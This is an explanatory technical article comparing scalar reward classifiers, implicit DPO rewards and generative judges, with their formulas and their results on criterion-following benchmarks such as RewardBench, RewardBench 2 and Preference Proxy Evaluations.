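# Scalar Classifiers, Implicit DPO Rewards and Generative Judges on Criterion-Following Benchmarks

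## How the three kinds of reward model score an answer

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. The answers usually come from a language model, and the score stands in for the opinion of a person who would otherwise have to read them all. Three kinds are in common use. A scalar classifier is a language model with its output layer replaced by a small component that returns one number per answer. An implicit DPO reward comes from a language model tuned on people's preferences with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and it reflects how much more probable the tuning made the answer. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict or rating as text.

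Public benchmarks rank all three kinds of reward model on the same test items, some of which depend only on whether an answer met a stated requirement. The three kinds compute scores differently, but they usually also differ in training data and base model, so a ranking alone is hard to interpret.

### Preference pairs, and why anyone scores answers

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and pick one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair records one comparison and consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels can also come from automatic checks against a known truth or from the verdicts of language models, both of which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025)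 list in *RewardBench 2*.

A preference pair records which answer won but seldom why. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that a model trained only on these outcomes has to infer the standard behind them and can learn the wrong one, such as preferring long answers to accurate ones.

Scores are useful because they extend to new answers, while pairs cover only answers that somebody has already compared. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy toward higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, without any retraining. Best-of-N needs only the best answer to score highest, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Developers also use scores to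 filter training data.

The benchmarks reuse the format of the training data. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing would win 50% of the time. Most RewardBench 2 items set one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers that rate to 25%.

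### Scalar classifiers

A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and its output layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a scalar classifier, engineers remove the output layer and attach a scoring head, usually a single linear layer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the default version. The prompt and the answer go in as one text, the code takes the hidden representation h at the last token, and the head multiplies it by a learned list of weights u:

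r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the score. The model writes nothing, and one pass over the text suffices.

Training needs a link between scores and preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies it. It gives each answer a hidden strength and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

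where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁). Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all preference pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the two answers score equally, the chosen one has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore dominate the training signal, and pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little.

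The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it, so training never fixes a zero point, and the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score of −14.5 therefore means something only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An experiment in Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* illustrates how hard a lone score can be to interpret. An off-the-shelf classifier returned 2.174 for the fragment "I love to" and −0.385 for "I love to walk". Fragments are unusual input for a model trained on whole answers, but the scores don't show that.

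### Implicit DPO rewards

DPO grew out of an attempt to skip the classifier. The older recipe first trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model where training started. That starting point is the reference model, π_ref, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty. For any reward r, the policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form:

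π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

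So a policy and its reference model together define a reward, whether or not anyone ever trained a separate reward model.

The last term looks fatal. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and computing it is hopeless in practice. But it contains x and no y. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

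r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so DPO puts the difference into the classifier's loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Each step makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

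To score an answer, an evaluator runs it through both models, and each assigns a probability to every token given the text before it. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses the implicit reward as the sum over tokens of β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. β doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher, because it is positive and the same for both, and RewardBench compares the log-ratios without it.

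The log-probability of an answer is a sum of terms that are zero or negative, so any language model tends to give long or unusually worded answers low totals. Subtracting the reference model's total removes much of this effect and leaves the change that training produced. To do this, an evaluator has to know which model the DPO run started from and be able to run it. RewardBench could score DPO models only where that model was available. Evaluators can leave the reference model out, but others have measured a drop in performance when they do.

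An implicit reward shares the classifier's main limitation. It can rank answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts, because one term in the reward cancels only when the prompt is the same.

### Generative judges

A generative judge keeps its output layer and produces text. A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf model given instructions, while a trained judge has been tuned for the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic formats.

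In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's question and two answers. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to give a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed notation (A, B or a tie) that a few lines of code can extract. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, which cannot happen with the other two families because they score each answer separately. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time. Their conservative remedy is to run the judge in both orders and award a win only if the same answer wins both times. Pairwise judging also scales badly, since four answers make six pairs and sixteen make 120.

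Absolute rating avoids both problems. The judge gets one answer at a time and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, in which the judge reasons step by step and then gives a whole-number score for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. These ratings are coarse, so answers that differ slightly get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the right one.

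A judge can also choose among several answers at once. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues showed each judge all four candidates and asked for the best. They also had each judge rate the answers separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever format gave that judge the better result. Ratings often tied, so a correct answer that tied with one other for the top rating got half a point, and one in a four-way tie got a quarter. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that takes a list of answers and writes out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking.

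Generative judges are slower because they write out text. Wang and colleagues report that their scalar classifiers take under a tenth of a second per task, while their judges take more than ten seconds.

One design falls between the classifier and the generative judge. It asks a language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, without generating any text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count it as a variant of the explicit reward model, alongside the classifier. The algebra supports this classification, at least when the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The output layer holds one list of weights per token, and the normalizing term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels in the subtraction. The score is then the hidden state h multiplied by the difference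 between the two lists of weights, which is the form of a linear scoring head.

### Two ways to state a requirement

Criterion-following means scoring an answer by whether it meets a stated requirement. The scorer can receive that requirement in two ways, and the difference matters when comparing kinds of reward model.

The criterion may be part of the user's prompt. The Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt comes with one answer that complies and three that do not, and small programs check compliance. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and one rejected answer has emoji only at the end of the whole answer. Malik and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether a compliant answer should win if it is otherwise poor. They therefore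 took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal, and dropped the harshest word-level constraints, where compliance visibly spoiled the answer.

All three kinds of reward model take the prompt as input, so each has access to a requirement of this kind, but the requirement may not affect the score.

The other route is to give the scorer a criterion separately from the user's prompt, which may not mention it. Yu and colleagues formalize the task as a function S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in plain language, Q is the prompt and X is an answer. In their example, brevity matters for a customer service chatbot, while detail matters for a research assistant. The correct ranking of two answers to the same prompt can therefore reverse when the principle changes. A scorer that never receives P ranks the answers the same way in both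 cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

Two benchmarks test criterion-following. RABench, from Yu and colleagues, has 1,002 rankings built on 50 principles. Four language models supplied the labels, and human annotators checked them. PrincipleBench, from Wang and colleagues, has 487 pairs in which one answer fulfils a principle, such as clarity or the absence of repetition, and the other does not. It includes only labels on which three human annotators agreed.

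A generative judge is the easiest of the three to give a separate criterion, because it already works from written instructions and a user can add the criterion in a sentence. This is harder with some trained judges. Wang and colleagues point out that RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM generate their own grading criteria, which users cannot replace.

A scalar classifier has no separate input for instructions, but they can be added to the text it scores. Yu and colleagues gave other reward models their principle this way, as a system prompt placed ahead of the user's message. The head then computes its score from the longer text, but if the training pairs never included such prompts, there is little reason to expect the score to move in the right direction. Wang and colleagues instead included principles in training. They showed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a prompt, an answer and a principle, trained it to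 produce "Yes" or "No", and used the difference in log-probability between the two as the reward. They class the result as a scalar model, and it accepts any principle a user writes.

For an implicit DPO reward, the criterion can go in front of the prompt in the same way, but both the policy and the reference model must receive it. The formula then holds with the longer prompt in place of x, and the term that depends only on the prompt still cancels. Here too, DPO training without separate criteria does not train the policy to use them.

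### One invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Answer without the letter u."

The compliant answer is "Air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones, and these reach the eye from every side." The violating answer is "Sunlight scatters off air molecules, and blue light scatters the most." The second is crisper and more natural, but it breaks the rule three times.

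The first example uses the implicit reward with β = 0.1. The compliant answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference model, so its reward is 0.1 × (−40 + 46) = 0.6. The violating answer has log-probabilities of −35 and −37, so its reward is 0.1 × (−35 + 37) = 0.2. The compliant answer scores 0.4 higher, which under Bradley-Terry gives it a 60% probability of being preferred. Including the missing prompt term, β log Z(x), would not change this gap. If that term were 3, the rewards would be 3.6 and 3.2.

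Without the reference model, the result reverses, because the policy gives the violating answer a higher log-probability (−35) than the compliant one (−40). The policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the violating answer, but DPO training reduced that ratio from about 8,100 under the reference model. The implicit reward favors the compliant answer because it measures this change rather than the policy's final probabilities.

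A classifier would return only two numbers, say 1.9 for the compliant answer and 0.7 for the violating one. The gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability that the compliant answer is preferred. A judge asked to compare the two might write that the violating answer contains "Sunlight", "molecules" and "blue", then choose the compliant one. If asked for ratings, it might return 8 for the compliant answer and 3 for the violating one.

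| Scorer | Compliant answer | Violating answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar classifier | 1.9 | 0.7 | Compliant |
| Implicit DPO reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | Compliant |
| Policy log-probability alone | −40 | −35 | Violating |
| Judge, absolute rating | 8 | 3 | Compliant |
| Judge, pairwise | better | worse | Compliant |

Any of these methods can pick the wrong answer. A classifier whose training pairs mostly rewarded fluent prose could return 0.7 and 1.9 instead. A judge can miss a letter or give both answers a 7. If someone moves the rule about the letter u out of the prompt and doesn't pass it to the scorer, every method scores two correct answers to a plain question about the sky, one of them better written.

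The three families can therefore fail on the same item for reasons that have nothing to do with their formulas. For classifiers and implicit rewards, the effect of the formula can at least be separated from the effect of training. Razin and colleagues stress that both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, so that only the computation of the reward differs. Judges are harder to match. A prompted judge may have had no reward training at all, and even Wang and colleagues, who trained both a one-token scorer and a reasoning judge to follow principles, built the scorer on a Llama model and the judge on Qwen3-32B. Leaderboards compare models that differ in all these ways, so if one family ranks higher on criterion-following, the cause could be how it computes the score or what it was trained on.

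## How the families ranked on the public leaderboards

The rankings below come from three public benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third. Only RewardBench has published results for classifiers, DPO models and generative judges. The other two compare classifiers with judges but list no DPO models in their main results. None of the three papers averages its scores by family, so the family averages below are plain means of the published scores.

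### RewardBench, section by section

Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 reward models on five sections of answer pairs:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets a clearly stronger answer against a weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that subtly miss the instruction.
- Safety (740) checks whether a scorer prefers refusals to harmful answers, and real answers to needless refusals.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code and mathematics against versions with errors.
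- Prior Sets (about 17,200) reuses the test portions of four older preference datasets.

The overall score averages the five sections, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. Lambert and colleagues also designed the benchmark with chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so a scorer gains nothing by favoring long answers.

Their table of the 20 best open models contains eight classifiers, nine DPO models and three judges. The last column of the table below shows how many points each section adds to the classifiers' overall lead over the DPO models.

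| Section | Classifiers (8) | DPO (9) | Judges (3) | Points added to lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 62.2 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 87.4 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 84.8 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 1.5 |
| Prior Sets | 74.0 | 52.3 | 70.4 (one judge) | 2.4 |
| Overall | 82.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 7.7 |

Classifiers score highest in every section, but Chat Hard, the section closest to criterion-following, accounts for only 0.3 points of their 7.7-point lead over the DPO models. Prior Sets accounts for 2.4 points despite its half weight, because the DPO models score barely above chance there. Without Prior Sets, the overall gap shrinks to 5.9 points.

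UltraRM-13b and PairRM had an obvious advantage on Prior Sets because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, they had been trained on the training portions of the same datasets. The Starling classifiers also did well there, without that training. Lambert and colleagues thought their own results outside Prior Sets overstated how good recent DPO models were.

DPO models and judges tie at 74.4 partly because two of the three judges have no Prior Sets score, so their overall figures average only the other four sections. Both are versions of Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation. On those four sections, classifiers average 83.0, DPO models 77.1 and judges 74.6. Nearly all of the gap between judges and DPO models comes from Chat Hard, since the two families are within a point of each other on the other three sections.

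### How far to trust a top-20 list

The models in this top-20 list were selected by overall score, so they are a poor sample for studying performance on Chat Hard.

Three DPO models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, score between 66.0 and 70.2 on Chat Hard. That is higher than most of the classifiers on the list, but the three were left off because they did badly on the easy Chat section and on Prior Sets. Adding them raises the DPO average on Chat Hard to 62.6, just above the classifiers' 62.2. The full results also include much weaker DPO models, some scoring below 40, so adding every model would lower the average again.

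The classifiers' average lead of 1.4 points over the DPO models on Chat Hard is best treated as a tie, because it depends on one model. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 76.8, eleven points more than any other classifier on the list. Without it, the classifier average drops to 60.1, slightly below the DPO average.

The restriction to open models matters even more for judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest Chat Hard score of any model in the paper, 80.6, although a second row under the same model name shows 63.5 without explanation. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo score 75.4 and 74.3, and GPT-4o scores 70.4. The eight closed judges in the full Chat Hard results average 64.3, against 51.7 for the three open ones. The closed judges' scores vary widely, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 44.5 is below chance.

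Generative judges rank last of the three families among open models, but a judge ranks first when closed models are included. The overall top ten consists of five classifiers and five judges. On Chat Hard alone, the top ten consists of four judges, four DPO models and two classifiers.

### What Chat Hard measures

All but 37 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test set that Zeng and colleagues built in 2023 to check whether language model judges detect when an answer fails to follow the instruction. Its five subsets differ in where the rejected answer comes from.

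- Natural (100 pairs) uses ordinary comparisons, with no attempt to trick the scorer.
- Neighbor (134) pairs a correct answer with one written for a similar but different prompt.
- GPTInst (92) does the same, except that GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt.
- GPTOut (47) uses an unhelpful answer that GPT-4 produced.
- Manual (46) contains hard cases that people put together by hand.

The last four subsets are adversarial. In an invented example of a Neighbor pair, a user asks how to store fresh basil, and the rejected answer gives excellent, accurate advice on drying it instead. These pairs test whether an answer addresses the request itself, which is broader than testing one explicit constraint such as a banned letter.

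The other 37 pairs, MT-Bench Hard, instead test whether a model can recognize general quality, since each sets an answer rated 7 or 8 out of 10 against one rated 5 or 6.

The same 20 open models average as follows on each subset.

| Subset | Pairs | Classifiers | DPO | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 81.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural | 100 | 90.8 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 47.6 | 66.9 | 29.5 |
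| GPTInst | 92 | 50.5 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| Manual | 46 | 47.8 | 58.0 | 51.4 |

Classifiers and DPO models nearly tie on Chat Hard overall, but they differ widely on its subsets. DPO models lead by 19 points on Neighbor and by 10 on Manual, while classifiers lead by 11 to 15 points on the other subsets. Neighbor is the largest subset, and it raises the DPO average. Without it, classifiers would average about 68 on Chat Hard, judges 61 and DPO models 58.

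Across all 319 adversarial pairs, the DPO models score highest at about 55%, followed by the classifiers at 51% and the judges at 41%. All three scores are poor, since random guessing would get 50%.

Individual models differ more than the averages do. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, trained with DPO, scores 83.6 on Neighbor. Starling-RM-34B, a much larger classifier, scores 31.3 because it preferred the answer to the wrong prompt in 92 of 134 pairs. Starling scores higher than Qwen on MT-Bench Hard (91.9 to 67.6) and Natural (91.0 to 71.0). Which model does better depends on whether the rejected answer is worse in general or only answers the wrong prompt.

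The GPTInst results cast doubt on whether DPO models are good at noticing when an answer misses the question. GPTInst has almost the same design as Neighbor, so that ability should carry over between the two subsets better than it does. The DPO models do worst of the three families on GPTInst. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat drops from 83.6 on Neighbor to 62.0 on GPTInst, and stablelm-2-12b-chat, another DPO model, drops from 73.1 to 18.5.

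Second, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very weak model with half a billion parameters, scores 75.4 on Neighbor, the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yet on the easiest pairs in the Chat section, which compare answers from GPT-4 Turbo and the small early chat model Alpaca 7B, it prefers GPT-4 Turbo's answer only 9% of the time. Its Neighbor score is therefore probably due to something other than careful reading.

A small classifier from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa model, gets all 37 MT-Bench Hard pairs right but none of the 93 pairs in GPTOut and Manual. Guessing would get about half of those 93 right. To be wrong that consistently, the classifier must be following some cue that favors the worse response in those two subsets.

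The DPO scores are also uncertain because each depends on having the right reference model. Lambert and colleagues note that Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models are documented only as "trained with DPO". When they used a similar but wrong reference model for a DPO policy, its accuracy fell to around chance. Without a reference model, each of 14 DPO models scored between 10 and 31 points lower on Chat Hard, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat lost 29. Its high score with the reference model the evaluators chose suggests that their choice was at least reasonable.

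### Precise instruction following on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 tests explicit requirements much more directly. Its Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) subset has 160 prompts with constraints checked by code, such as a banned letter. Random guessing would score 25%.

Malik and colleagues paired real user queries that had not appeared in public datasets with constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that code can verify. They removed combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names attached to a question unrelated to programming. Five strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers because the task was too hard for weaker ones. The researchers then checked by hand that following the constraint had not made the compliant answer worse.

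Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier from the Chinese developer Skywork, has the highest score in the table of leading models at 66.3, or 106 of the 160 prompts. Two prompted judges from Google come next, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 57.5. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a trained judge from Contextual AI, ties with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.4.

Below them, the families are mixed in the ranking. Claude Opus 4 and two 70-billion-parameter classifiers all score 41.9. Ten of the 15 classifiers score between 35 and 45, including Skywork's earlier classifier on Llama-3.1-8B at 42.5. Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% on this subset, but 18 of the 21 models in their table score above 40%.

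For the averages below, the judges are the six models that Malik and colleagues mark as judges, and the classifiers are the other 15, though a few of these labels are disputable.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Classifiers (15) | Judges (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| Precise IF | 44.5 | 53.2 |
| Math | 69.1 | 78.2 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Focus | 94.0 | 89.5 |
| Ties | 78.9 | 82.3 |
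| Average | 75.9 | 78.6 |

Judges lead classifiers by a mean of 8.7 points on Precise IF, compared with 2.7 on the overall average. This lead doesn't depend on a single model, unlike the classifiers' small lead over DPO on Chat Hard. The gap between the medians is even larger (54.4 for judges and 42.8 for classifiers) because one exceptional classifier raises its family's mean. The best classifier still beats every judge, and the 31-point spread among classifiers is more than three times the gap between the two families' means.

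The judges lead by about the same amount on Math, so their advantage isn't specific to constraints either. They trail on Focus, the successor to Chat Hard's adversarial pairs, where they average 89.5 and classifiers average 94.0. Malik and colleagues built Focus in the LLMBar style by slightly rewriting a user's prompt, collecting answers to the rewritten versions and using those as the three wrong choices.

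Focus and Precise IF both test whether an answer does what the user requested, but the order of the families reverses between them. It is therefore too broad to say that judges follow criteria better, even on this one leaderboard. A violation in Focus changes what the whole answer is about, while a violation in Precise IF may be one missing emoji or one forbidden letter in an otherwise fine answer.

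The table includes no DPO models, so it can't show where they would have ranked on explicit constraints. It is also another selected sample. A Stanford database of item-level results on the benchmark from Malik and colleagues has responses from 188 models, nine times as many as the table.

The order at the top changes quickly. The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark for Testing How Well AI* (2025) placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the leaders when the benchmark launched in June 2025. The model is seventh overall in the table, behind three classifiers and three other judges. The table's newest models date from 2025, so it doesn't include the judges of late 2026.

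### IFEval pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark to predict how well a reward model works in training. One part uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other part uses five established tests whose answers code can check. One of these, IFEval, resembles Precise IF because its prompts contain verifiable instructions.

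To build the pairs, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model and used IFEval's code to mark each one correct or incorrect. They did this with each of four models and generally discarded prompts where under 10% or over 90% of the answers were correct. From each remaining prompt they drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of up to 2,560 pairs, many more items than Precise IF has. The models made these errors without being asked to, which also distinguishes the pairs from LLMBar's adversarial ones.

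On the IFEval pairs, classifiers score higher on average than generative judges, the reverse of the order on Precise IF. Nine classifiers score between 54% and 64%, averaging about 60%, and the best result comes from InternLM2-7B-Reward, a fairly small classifier. Frick and colleagues also ran three prompted judges (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B) with two prompts each, and the six combinations score between 56% and 58%, averaging 56.5%. A baseline that uses only length scores 52%.

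The same judges do well elsewhere in the benchmark, but their skill at spotting wrong solutions did not help them much in spotting broken instructions. With the better of its two prompts, Claude 3.5 gets 86% on pairs from the mathematics test MATH, where the best classifier gets 79%, but Claude 3.5 reaches only 58% on IFEval.

These scores may also matter little for training. Frick and colleagues used each of the nine classifiers to label data for a separate DPO run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Across the nine, IFEval accuracy correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at about 0.16. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was second best on IFEval but produced the lowest-rated model. This is weak evidence, since there are only nine data points and the scores are rounded, but it doesn't support choosing a reward model by its IFEval score.

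The two instruction-following tests can be roughly compared by rescaling scores so that guessing is 0% and a perfect result is 100%. Before rescaling, guessing scores 50% on IFEval pairs and 25% on Precise IF. Skywork's older Llama-3.1-8B classifier, which has scores on both tests, gets a rescaled 22% on IFEval pairs and 23% on Precise IF, so the tests seem about equally hard for it. Classifiers average 21% on IFEval pairs and 26% on Precise IF, while judges average 13% and 38%. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the judges, but no judge appears in both tables. The judges on RewardBench 2 are newer models and used different prompts.

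## Do implicit DPO rewards trail classifiers trained on the same data?

DPO models usually rank below classifiers on public leaderboards, and recent results are similar. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across different preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B picks the right answer in 55.4% of pairs. Four classifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters get between 61.9% and 70.0%, but these models were not all trained on the same preference data.

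Three groups have come close to comparing classifiers and DPO models trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs. Two found that classifiers generalize better in most of their tests, and one found that DPO models do. The first two groups share an author, Yong Lin, so their results are not fully independent.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier and a DPO policy from each of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on one of three preference datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and people supplied those in HH-RLHF and Arena, a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, with three random seeds per setup.

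On unused pairs from the training dataset, DPO and the classifiers scored almost the same, at 76.7% and 76.6% averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the unfamiliar datasets, DPO fell to 63.5% and the classifiers to 66.3%. The classifiers had the higher average on unfamiliar datasets in all nine combinations, by between 1.0 and 4.9 points.

Two further experiments with Gemma-2B each changed one thing. In one, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new answers and GPT-4 labeled them. DPO did worse than the classifiers in both. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues report an average drop of 3% relative to classifiers and a maximum drop of 7%.

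The classifier's lead is less consistent on individual test sets. With Gemma-2B, DPO was ahead on four of the 15 unfamiliar test sets, by at most 1.3 points, and its largest deficit was 5.0 points.

A few points of accuracy can still matter in training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which a policy writes several answers, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The starting policy won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9% when a classifier chose the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

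Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found a gap even on data similar to the training data. They trained classifiers and implicit rewards from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback pairs held out from training, the classifiers averaged 75.2% and the implicit rewards 64.6%. The average gap on the same dataset in the earlier experiments was under 2 points.

The amount of training data could explain much of that difference. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five epochs, until both kinds of model ordered more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, for one epoch with classifiers and two with DPO. If implicit rewards need more examples than classifiers to generalize, they would trail by a lot in the small experiment and only slightly in the large one. Neither group tested this by varying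 the amount of data.

### How a DPO reward can depend on exact words

Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the gap. They analyze how one training step on a single preference pair changes the score of another answer. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the hidden representations, so training changes only the classifier's scoring head or the DPO policy's output layer.

For the classifier, the score of a new answer changes by

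Δr(new) = η · g · h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

Here h is again the hidden representation, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Its wording affects the score only through h, and language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations.

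For DPO, the corresponding expression compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient ρ. Suppose the new answer has token a at some position, where the model's probabilities are p, and the chosen answer has token b at some position, where they are q. Then

ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v)q(v)

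The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Comparisons with the rejected answer use the same coefficient with a minus sign.

Suppose the model gives "sure" and "certainly" a probability of 0.5 each at both positions, and the chosen answer has "sure". If the new answer also has "sure", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and this comparison raises the new answer's reward. If the new answer has "certainly", ρ is −0.5, and the comparison lowers its reward by the same amount, even though the two words mean the same thing here, because raising the probability of one lowers that of the other.

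Razin and colleagues also prove a sharper result for one-token answers. For example, a DPO policy trained to prefer "yes" to "no" has 50% accuracy when tested on "certainly" against "nope". The output layer has a separate list of weights for each token, and training changes only the lists for tokens that appeared as answers. Any change in reward is therefore the same for "certainly" and "nope", and the difference between their rewards stays at zero. A classifier can get the new pair right if the base model's representations already place "certainly" near "yes" and "nope" near "no".

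Real training also changes the representations, so a controlled experiment tested the prediction without freezing any weights. The prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen answers agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of model learned these phrases perfectly. When tested on new wording, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the classifiers still got everything right, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

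Competition between synonyms could produce such a reversal. A shared first word could too, since two of the four rejected phrases in training began with "My", as did the agreeing phrases in the test. Either way, the reward depended on wording rather than meaning. The setup is extreme, though, with eight stock phrases and 50 passes over 80 prompts.

The larger UltraFeedback experiment is closer to normal use. GPT-4.1 rewrote the test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The experiment also tested the same models on mathematics and code, which differ greatly from ordinary chat.

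| Test set, after training on UltraFeedback | Classifier | Implicit DPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unused pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

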